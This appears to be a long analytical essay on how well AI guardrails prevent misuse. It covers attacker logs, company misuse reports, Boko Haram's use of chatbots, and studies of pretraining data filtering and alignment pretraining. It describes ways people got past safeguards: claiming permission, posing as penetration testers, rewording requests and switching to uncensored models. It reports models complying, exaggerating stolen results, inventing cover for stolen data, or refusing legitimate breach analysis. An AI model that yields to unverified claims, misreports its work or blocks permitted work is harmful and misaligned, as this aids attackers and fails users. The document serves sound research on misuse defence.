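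The record supports, with some confidence, the claim that small groups have repeatedly got round guardrails on abusive and sexual material within days or weeks, and that this was still happening in 2026. In October, Kern (2026) reported in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* that researchers had got past OpenAI's and Google's filters against nude images, and that newer models were said to be more susceptible. None of these public cases shows users getting reliable help with a biological weapon from a heavily defended product, but people who managed that would be unlikely to announce it.

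### Making the failure illegal

In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each blocked Grok. They lifted the blocks within 5 to 22 days, the last two after the company promised or introduced further safeguards. Regulators in Britain and Ireland opened investigations, and 35 American state attorneys general demanded that xAI stop Grok from generating sexual deepfakes.

The European Union has gone further by changing its main law on AI. Since 2 December 2026, the law has prohibited "nudification" apps, which make people in photographs appear naked (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

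A ban can change how much effort a company puts into its guardrails, and the Grok case suggests that this matters a good deal. X's block on generating pictures of real people in underwear applied only where such pictures were illegal, so users elsewhere had the same model and tool without the block. But a ban doesn't make a filter harder to get round, and it will do little to stop someone running an altered open-weight model at home.

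## Records of people who misused models

Most people who get past a guardrail to commit a crime don't announce it, but some leave files on computers that investigators later examine. AI companies also keep records of the accounts they ban, and a researcher has interviewed former members of a terrorist group that used chatbots.

### Logs from attackers' computers

Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run on the user's computer and leave a log of their requests there. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses logs that Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected from attackers' machines. The attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online and were using mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). They asked for malicious software, help running frauds, and help finding security holes in other people's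 systems.

Biasini concludes that guardrails gave little protection on any of the products. The attackers used no sophisticated workarounds, and usually only had to say they were allowed to do what they asked for. Biasini gives neither the number of logs nor a refusal rate, so it is unknown how often the models refused. The individual cases are more mixed than the conclusion suggests.

| What the user was doing | How the model reacted | Result |
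|---|---|---|
| Mass email, with tens of millions of records | Called the plan "phishing-adjacent", then gave way after one unverified claim | A working but unreliable system |
| Breaking into Telegram apps | Refused, so the attacker switched to an uncensored model | The second model's agent copied a database of over 1,300 users |
| Testing Brazilian shopping and health sites | Refused two requests, but accepted "it's my own site" for others | About 1.9 million passwords tried, none successful |
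| Getting into live camera services without an account | Took more than 4,200 actions for a user who called it a hacking contest | Access to recordings, but a failed attempt to take over a server |
| Automated break-ins, mainly in South-East Asia | Little or no sign of refusal | Several successful break-ins |
| Looking for flaws in a company's authorised reward programme | Cooperated | More than 40 findings, apparently legitimate |

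As the last case shows, a claim of permission works so well because the model usually can't check it. Many companies pay outsiders to look for flaws in their systems, and these people make the same requests as criminals but truthfully say they have permission. Some of Talos's logs include requests from the model for proof, such as a link to the company's reward programme, though sometimes the user only had to repeat that the work was for one. Verifying users' identities, as OpenAI does for some professionals, seems a better remedy than training the model to refuse more requests.

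Guardrails can do harm when they block legitimate requests. Cisco Talos reports that when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, suffered a break-in in July 2026, its main hosted model refused to analyse the evidence, which delayed the response.

The email case is harder to excuse because the problem was visible without checking anyone's identity. The model had already seen that the addresses came from unrelated companies' customer lists. When the user said the addresses belonged to former members of his own site, the model accepted this and made up an explanation for the lists' names.

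How much the models helped depended heavily on the user. Beginners got software that worked badly and couldn't improve it, while skilled attackers got sophisticated tools. The email system failed a standard authentication check throughout the logged period, and Gmail began to limit its messages. In another case, an attacker's tool for stealing passwords and keys had a list of 9,180 targets and collected data from 54. No conversations survived to show whether a model ever refused. A third attacker had AI throughout his servers and up to 582 hijacked computers mining cryptocurrency, but the recovered conversations don't connect the AI to the mining software.

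Logs like these also leave out almost everyone who gave up. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot to help them break into a network, and 900 stop at the first refusal. The other 100 carry on, and some of them later expose their files. A researcher who studied those files would see the guardrails fail nearly every time, even though they had stopped nine people in ten. The real proportion of people stopped could be far lower, but researchers can't work it out from Talos's collection. The collection also leaves out attackers careful enough not to expose their logs, who may be better at getting what they want.

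### Detection after the other guardrails have failed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic, which detected the campaign, confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded.

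Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. But Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported stolen passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check everything it reported.

Claude's safety training hindered the attackers at first. They overcame it by posing as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences, much as the people in Talos's logs did. Each task they gave Claude also looked legitimate by itself.

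Monitoring can catch what a filter misses in such a case because it covers an account's activity over time. A single network scan could be legitimate, but one consultant's ordinary work could not involve thousands of requests, several a second, against dozens of organisations. Anthropic says the sustained activity triggered detection in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, its investigators traced the operation, banned accounts as they found them, warned victims and worked with the authorities. The company then improved its filters for hacking and began building systems to detect such campaigns earlier.

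Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long it ran before anyone noticed. That delay matters more than the ten days of bans, because an attacker sending two requests a second makes 7,200 requests in every hour that nobody notices.

A ban also can't undo what a user has already done. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed on its access to victims' networks to other teams, who could continue without Claude. In one of Talos's cases, a model objected to a man flooding websites with traffic, but only after he had his tools.

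Someone who needs only a little help from a model may never create a pattern that monitoring can detect. DW reports that in May 2025 a 16-year-old in Finland wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates. Help with a manifesto looks very different from an attack on 30 organisations. Monitoring should work better against an amateur trying to make a biological weapon, if Anthropic is right that this would take dozens of answers over weeks or months.

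GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review from August 2026, groups monitoring with access control, which limits who can use a model. The two depend on each other, since banning a user achieves little if they can quickly open another account.

### What companies publish

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include hacking, propaganda, surveillance of dissidents, weapons development, biological misuse and a network of fake dating apps. *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (Constantin, 2026) links some of the cases to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. In another case, hackers used Claude to search 1.8 million Android apps for secrets (Paganini, 2026, *Hackers Used Claude to Hunt for Secrets in 1.8 Million Android Apps*).

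Anthropic says these are the most notable and novel cases it has found and "aren't typical misuse". It disrupted the activity in every case, but it could only report operations it had noticed. Without an estimate of how many it missed, nobody can work out how often its monitoring succeeds.

Only one case involved Claude Fable or a Mythos-class model, and in that case someone was using the model's answers to train a rival model. This may mean the stronger guardrails on those models work. But attackers had also had much less opportunity to misuse them, because Fable had been public only since June and Anthropic had limited access to Mythos.

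Google publishes similar reports. In *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, Larsen (2026), a member of its threat intelligence team, writes that Google had for the first time found criminals exploiting a previously unknown software flaw with an attack that the company believes AI helped develop. Google Cloud describes a hacking group that gave Gemini invented professional scenarios while looking for flaws in TP-Link's network equipment. This shows what the group wanted, but not that Gemini found any usable flaws.

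Someone whose server had been hacked gave the attacker's files to security researchers at OpenAnalysis. They found that the attacker had used Claude Code for most of the attacks and OpenAI's Codex for a smaller number, according to *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. The files included records of policy violations, so the products' safeguards had reacted at least some of the time. But VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* reports that once an agent accepted the attacker's premise, it could continue through several stages of a break-in.

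Outsiders also recovered the logs of an attack on Mexican government bodies. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) reports that the attacker tried workarounds, kept rewording requests to Claude and ended up with about 150 gigabytes of sensitive data, so the guardrails evidently hindered the attacker but didn't stop the theft.

Most of these cases involve Claude, but that doesn't show it is the easiest model to misuse. Anthropic publishes long accounts of its own failures, and Claude Code is popular with programmers, including those who commit crimes. A company with few published cases might have excellent guardrails, monitor misuse poorly, or withhold cases for legal reasons.

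### Boko Haram's AI units

Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge has studied misuse through interviews, without relying on logs or companies. Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the interviewees said that both main factions had set up special units to put commanders' questions to chatbots. Foreign jihadists trained selected members between 2023 and 2025, including in how to get round guardrails. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session.

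The former members said AI had helped them with explosives, captured weapons and tactics. One said its advice had made their bombs more powerful. Another said the group had learned that it sometimes made sense to send 20 fighters where it had once sent 200 and lost 60. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," a third told Juelich, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

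It is hard to judge how much the tools actually helped. Juelich didn't measure the improvement, and doesn't claim that AI enabled any attack the group couldn't have carried out without it. Most lower-ranking fighters weren't allowed to use the tools, so some interviewees may have been repeating what others told them. Google disputes the findings in The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*, saying its experts reviewed the work and found the answers too vague to lead to misuse. Google has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but an armed group could also credit a chatbot with an improvement that came from practice.

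The guardrails blocked some requests, and ADF Magazine, which covers African security, quotes Juelich's finding that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards". After a refusal, trained members could ask their foreign contacts for help, and they moved to another account when a company blocked one. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that their trainers had also supplied laptops with encryption software and VPNs, which hide a user's location. Bans work poorly against an organisation like this, because accounts are much easier to replace than trained members.

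The methods that the former members described mostly date from before 2025, so they can't show whether today's guardrails would stop the same people. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) cites more recent tests by GAO, in which investigators got attack plans from four leading chatbots. The New York Times reports a July 2026 test by the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, which sent thousands of requests based on real terrorism cases to more than two dozen models. The models fully refused 57% of the requests overall and about 80% of those about explosives, but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons.

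Even a model that fully refuses 80% of harmful requests offers little protection against people trained to try again, though its other answers may still be useless for building a bomb.

### Moving to another model

Boko Haram's members used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek interchangeably. Daniel Byman, a terrorism expert at Georgetown University, told The New York Times that terrorist groups were "mixing and matching" systems to avoid guardrails. If all of these models are capable of answering a question, a refusal from one may only send the user to a less careful company's model.

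A single company rarely sees users move from its model to another. Anthropic acknowledges that it can observe only the use of Claude, so it can't tell whether someone it bans has given up or is making the same request elsewhere. Companies can share what they learn about attackers, and Anthropic says it does, but nobody can ban a user from a model that runs on the user's own computer.

Yet the attackers in Talos's logs mostly used closed models, even though they could have downloaded one without refusals. Perhaps the closed models were better at the work, or their guardrails caused so little trouble that attackers had no reason to switch. In the second case, stricter guardrails would drive some attackers to downloaded models, and how much this protected people would depend on how much worse those models were at the work.

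An attacker who was breaking into Telegram apps spent a long time trying to persuade one model to help, then turned to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. The delay did not protect the people in the database.

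## Experiments that change the training data instead

An attacker who switches to a downloaded model with its refusals removed can get whatever help that model is able to give. A developer could limit this help by removing dangerous material from the data before training, as a reader of Astral Codex Ten proposed in 2022. If the critics are right that the fault lies in the training data, this should work better than any guardrail, because users can't extract information that the model never learned.

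Testing the idea properly means training at least two models from scratch, one with the material and one without. Stella Biderman, a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that such work is rare in public research because it costs so much. She said the large companies could afford it but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

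### Leaving out the dangerous biology

Biderman's group and the UK AI Security Institute ran the best-known public test, reported in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights.

They first had a language model list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on risky biology. A simple program then searched the training text for those terms. More than nine in ten documents passed this check and went straight into the training set. The strict version of the filter discarded the rest, which made up 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage and restored about half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed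 to train the model.

Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones saw some documents twice to make up the difference.

O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions are fairly harmless in themselves but close to what someone building a biological weapon would need to know. A model can score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, while random guessing should score 25%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately and couldn't compare them.

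The comparison model was trained on unfiltered data and then given circuit breaking, a strong form of safety training that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text.

| Test | Data filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Much less knowledge than the unfiltered model | Slightly less still |
| Answers rated one at a time | No better than guessing | Slightly worse protection |
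| Retraining on Wikipedia articles | No knowledge regained | Protection soon lost |
| Retraining on 305 million tokens of threat-related biology | Substantial resistance throughout | Protection lost far sooner |
| Relevant text supplied with the question | No protection | Protection held |
| Retraining and supplied text together | No protection | No protection |

The first two rows give the critics little support. Data filtering did about as well as good safety training against users who only ask questions. Scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension hardly changed with either method.

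Models trained on filtered data resisted retraining for 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). A little retraining undoes refusals, and most defences added after pretraining fail within a few hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is still not many. The retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used roughly 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. Anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They think a lack of good material would hinder an attacker more than a lack of computing power, because the WMDP documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. This is plausible for an amateur, but a group with a trained biologist could probably collect much of that material again, since the text the filter removed came from web pages.

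The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn. This gave no convincing benefit beyond data filtering, and the models' scores on the threat questions sometimes went up.

### When the user supplies the information

The fifth row of the table shows the main weakness. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract with the question. A chatbot with web search could fetch the abstract itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety methods, gives this as a reason why changes to training can't guarantee much on their own.

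O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker who can find the right page gains little from having a model read it. That seems too optimistic, because in GAO's test the chatbots helped mainly by turning existing information into a workable plan within hours. A capable model trained without that information could still do much of this work if the user knew which papers to give it.

The same weakness can be useful in a hosted product. A developer could train a model without the dangerous biology and connect it to a database of that material only for verified scientists. Other users would get the same model without access to the database.

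### How much knowledge disappears

Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and reported a 33% reduction in harmful ability. The model's score on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so they measured only the part above that:

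(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.67

The model had little knowledge to remove. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, a score of 33.7% means that it knows roughly 12% of them, and a score of 30.8% means roughly 8%. The filtered model did not do significantly worse on general knowledge, prose or code. Chen and colleagues did not retrain it on harmful material, so their study can't show whether such training would restore the missing knowledge.

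The researchers tried six ways of spotting dangerous documents. A large model following written instructions was the most accurate on test examples written by a language model. But when they added a second check of this kind to their chosen classifier, the trained model's weapons score rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the invented examples. A developer has to train a model on the filtered data to find out how well a filter works.

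Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing single words and phrases from the training data, because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2's training text was meant to be English, but the model picked up some basic French from quotations scattered through it. Removing every document that contains an unwanted fragment would also discard a great deal of harmless text.

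Their models, with up to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to be seriously dangerous, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge while keeping biology. They measured the loss by how much computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical articles equally well. For the largest model, removing individual tokens made training about 7,000 times less efficient on medicine, compared with about 30 times for removing whole documents. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from two medical exams. One answered a patient's question by saying that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". Scores fell a little in biology and did not fall noticeably in subjects outside biology and medicine.

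Both effects grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging for developers of much larger ones. The retraining results are more mixed. Rathi and Radford compared their models with one that had undergone unlearning, a kind of later training meant to erase knowledge. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after token removal as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after document removal. O'Brien and colleagues had also removed documents, and found an advantage of more than ten times over later training. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they differ in subject, model size and the defence used for comparison, but they show that the advantage isn't always tenfold.

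Some developers already filter their data. OpenAI said that it had removed harmful text, especially on hazardous biology, from the training data of its gpt-oss models. In the experiment described earlier, Microsoft's researchers stopped gpt-oss-20b from refusing by training it on a single request, but the model may still answer questions about hazardous biology badly because of this filtering. Reflection removed sexual content and personal data before training its Beam model, but its *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work.

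### Hacking and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried the method in October 2026 on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so as not to extend what freely available models could do. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, by Baptista (2026), describes growing fears at the time that more autonomous AI would make hacking much worse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, by Constantin (2026), gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws.

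| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the material from the training data doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The released version of K3.1 Pro still improved on its predecessor by nearly 48 percentage points, about a sixth less than the 57 points gained by the version without the cuts.

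The most likely explanation is that most of the ability to exploit software comes from general programming skill. Someone looking for a security hole has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does, spot the mistake and test the idea, as any programmer does when fixing bugs. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and a developer could hardly remove those skills and still sell the model to programmers. By contrast, a model can't work out a fact about a particular virus from general intelligence and has to read it somewhere.

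The case is not a clean test, however, because K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, and it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking. A model trained on no text about cyberattacks might have scored lower. The result also depends on how thorough the cuts were.

Even a much deeper cut would have protected few people, because DeepSeek's model was available and scored higher than the released Kimi. Data filtering by one developer can delay misuse only if its model would otherwise have been more capable than the others available.

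### The cost of leaving things out

Data filtering takes little computation, and its main problems come from mistakes. The strict filter used by O'Brien and colleagues discarded many documents that their own classifier would have kept. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little, but warn that the loss may affect the model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier can still work if the developer sets it to discard more text, but it then discards more harmless text too. They chose medicine as their subject, and a model without medical knowledge is useless to a doctor. A model without virology would be nearly as useless to someone developing a vaccine. OpenAI can loosen its live filters for a verified biologist, but that can't supply knowledge the model never learned.

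A developer also can't patch a data filter after release, whereas Anthropic could often adjust its live filters within ten days. If a developer finds that its data filter missed a whole category of documents, it has to retrain the model or fall back on guardrails. Training a model with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens takes about 20,000 hours on a single high-end chip. A research group can afford that, but leading models are much larger.

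### Learning good behaviour from the start

Experiments on behaviours such as abuse, bigotry and obedience to harmful requests have had different results. The most successful ones keep the bad text in the training data and change what the model learns from it.

An early example is *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* by Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), whose models had only 124 million weights and trained on 3.3 billion tokens. They compared five ways of building people's preferences into pretraining. One was plain data filtering. The best overall was conditional training, in which an automatic scorer rates every sentence and the software puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learns to predict both kinds of text, each with its marker:

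P(sentence | good) and P(sentence | bad)

The software always supplies the "good" marker when somebody uses the model. The model's output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining, and it remained less toxic when software searched for requests that would provoke abuse. Adding conditional training after ordinary pretraining worked much less well, even when it used nearly half as much text as the pretraining itself. This supports the critics' view that it is better to teach a model well from the start than to correct it later.

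Korbak and colleagues argued against removing the bad text, partly because doing so damages a model's abilities and partly because less varied text can make a model less robust. But their method leaves the bad behaviour in the model, where a single marker can bring it out. Chen and colleagues raise the same objection to leaving dangerous knowledge in a model, since a workaround might still bring it out.

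Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined several methods in a model with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and filtered out the worst. They had a language model rewrite harmful pages to explain what was wrong, which produced 100 billion tokens. A page offering a picture postcard of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses, and into essays on ethics. They also inserted a warning tag into harmful passages during training, and when the model wrote an answer, the software steered it away from words likely to lead to the tag.

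The attack success rate fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on standard ability tests and a modest rise in false refusals. Filtering does not seem to account for most of the drop. O'Brien and colleagues report that Maini and colleagues found that, after safety training, models trained only on filtered text were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on all the text. In O'Brien and colleagues' own attacks on these models, the filtered versions did not consistently resist hostile retraining any better.

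### What models read about AI

Internet text also contains many stories, articles and forum posts about AI systems that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model told that it is an AI behaves like the AI systems in those texts. The researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights and gave each one scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was harmful but tempting for an AI with goals of its own.

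| Training text | Harmful choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would make the harmful choice half the time. The 45% and 51% are both close to that, so these small models may simply have had no strong leaning. The effect of the good examples is much too large to explain this way. It also carried over to scenarios the researchers had written no documents about, while the effect of the bad examples did not.

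All four models then went through the same safety training. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time and the ordinary model 34%. The model trained on extra bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses a behaviour more easily when the model is more familiar with it.

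Adding the good examples lowered scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points on average. Most of the benefit remained when they were added only in the last tenth, or even the last hundredth, of pretraining, so a developer could apply the method to a model it already has. However, the study looked at what an AI does of its own accord, and the researchers didn't test whether users could persuade the model to behave badly. The safety training was also simpler than what leading developers use.

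### When toxic text helped

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) challenge the critics most directly in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with a billion weights on a fixed amount of C4, the cleaned-up web collection, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan share rose from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They then tried several ways to make each model less toxic and scored its output from 0 to 100.

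| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Written instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the one that wasn't, but it was the less toxic of the two after every treatment. The benefit generally peaked when 4chan made up around 10% to 15% of the training data, then began to shrink.

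Li and colleagues explain this by the way a model stores ideas. Inside a network, an idea such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction, and a model has more ideas to store than it has independent directions, so some have to overlap. They define the entanglement of an idea as its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement of toxicity = max |v(toxicity) · v(other idea)|

Each v has length one, so the result is 0 if the direction for toxicity is at right angles to the directions for all other ideas, and 1 if it coincides with one of them. Steering pushes the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it writes. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with frank talk about illness, every push away from toxicity also pushes the model 0.8 times as far from frank talk about illness. The developer then has to push gently to avoid damaging the model, but could push much harder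 if the overlap were 0.2.

In a miniature network trained on artificial data, an idea that rarely appeared was badly entangled with others, and became less so as the researchers added examples of it. They couldn't measure entanglement as directly in the larger models. But simple probes of the model trained on the most 4chan data were, on average, about one percentage point better at recognising toxic text than probes of the model trained on none. This difference is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

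The strongest steering made the 4chan model worse at predicting text. It typically gave the correct next word only a little over half the probability it had given before. Weak steering did almost no damage and still left the model less toxic than the C4 model was after strong steering. On a second set of openings, taken from RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model's advantage was much smaller after accounting for the damage.

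The evidence on workarounds is even weaker. Li and colleagues ran an automated attack with 200 harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded 80% of the time against one model and 82% against the other. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time against the C4 model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. That is a difference of 15 requests, which could be due to chance.

Here the model that had learned more bad things made the safer product, which is the opposite of what the simple form of the critics' argument implies. Recognising abuse and producing it seem to draw on much of the same learning, and a guardrail depends on recognising abuse to stop the model from producing it.

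Two facts limit how much these results weaken the argument. First, the comparison model was also trained on some abuse, because C4 still contains some harmful pages. Wolf and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to a model in which the bad behaviour is entirely absent, but nobody in these experiments trained such a model. Second, the benefit depends on the guardrails staying in place. If a developer releases the weights, users can switch off the steering, which leaves them with the more toxic of the two models. They could presumably also steer it towards toxicity easily, since it is easy to steer away.

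O'Brien and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results with their own. Dangerous knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so removing the documents removes the knowledge. Toxicity and willingness to obey a harmful request need no precise knowledge, and a model can piece them together from material found almost everywhere. For example, it can form an insult from words it learned in harmless sentences.

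Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment fits this account. They trained their chatbots to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other questions. It could apparently recognize medicine as the subject missing from its training data, which is much easier than judging whether a familiar word is being used cruelly. However, it was poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.
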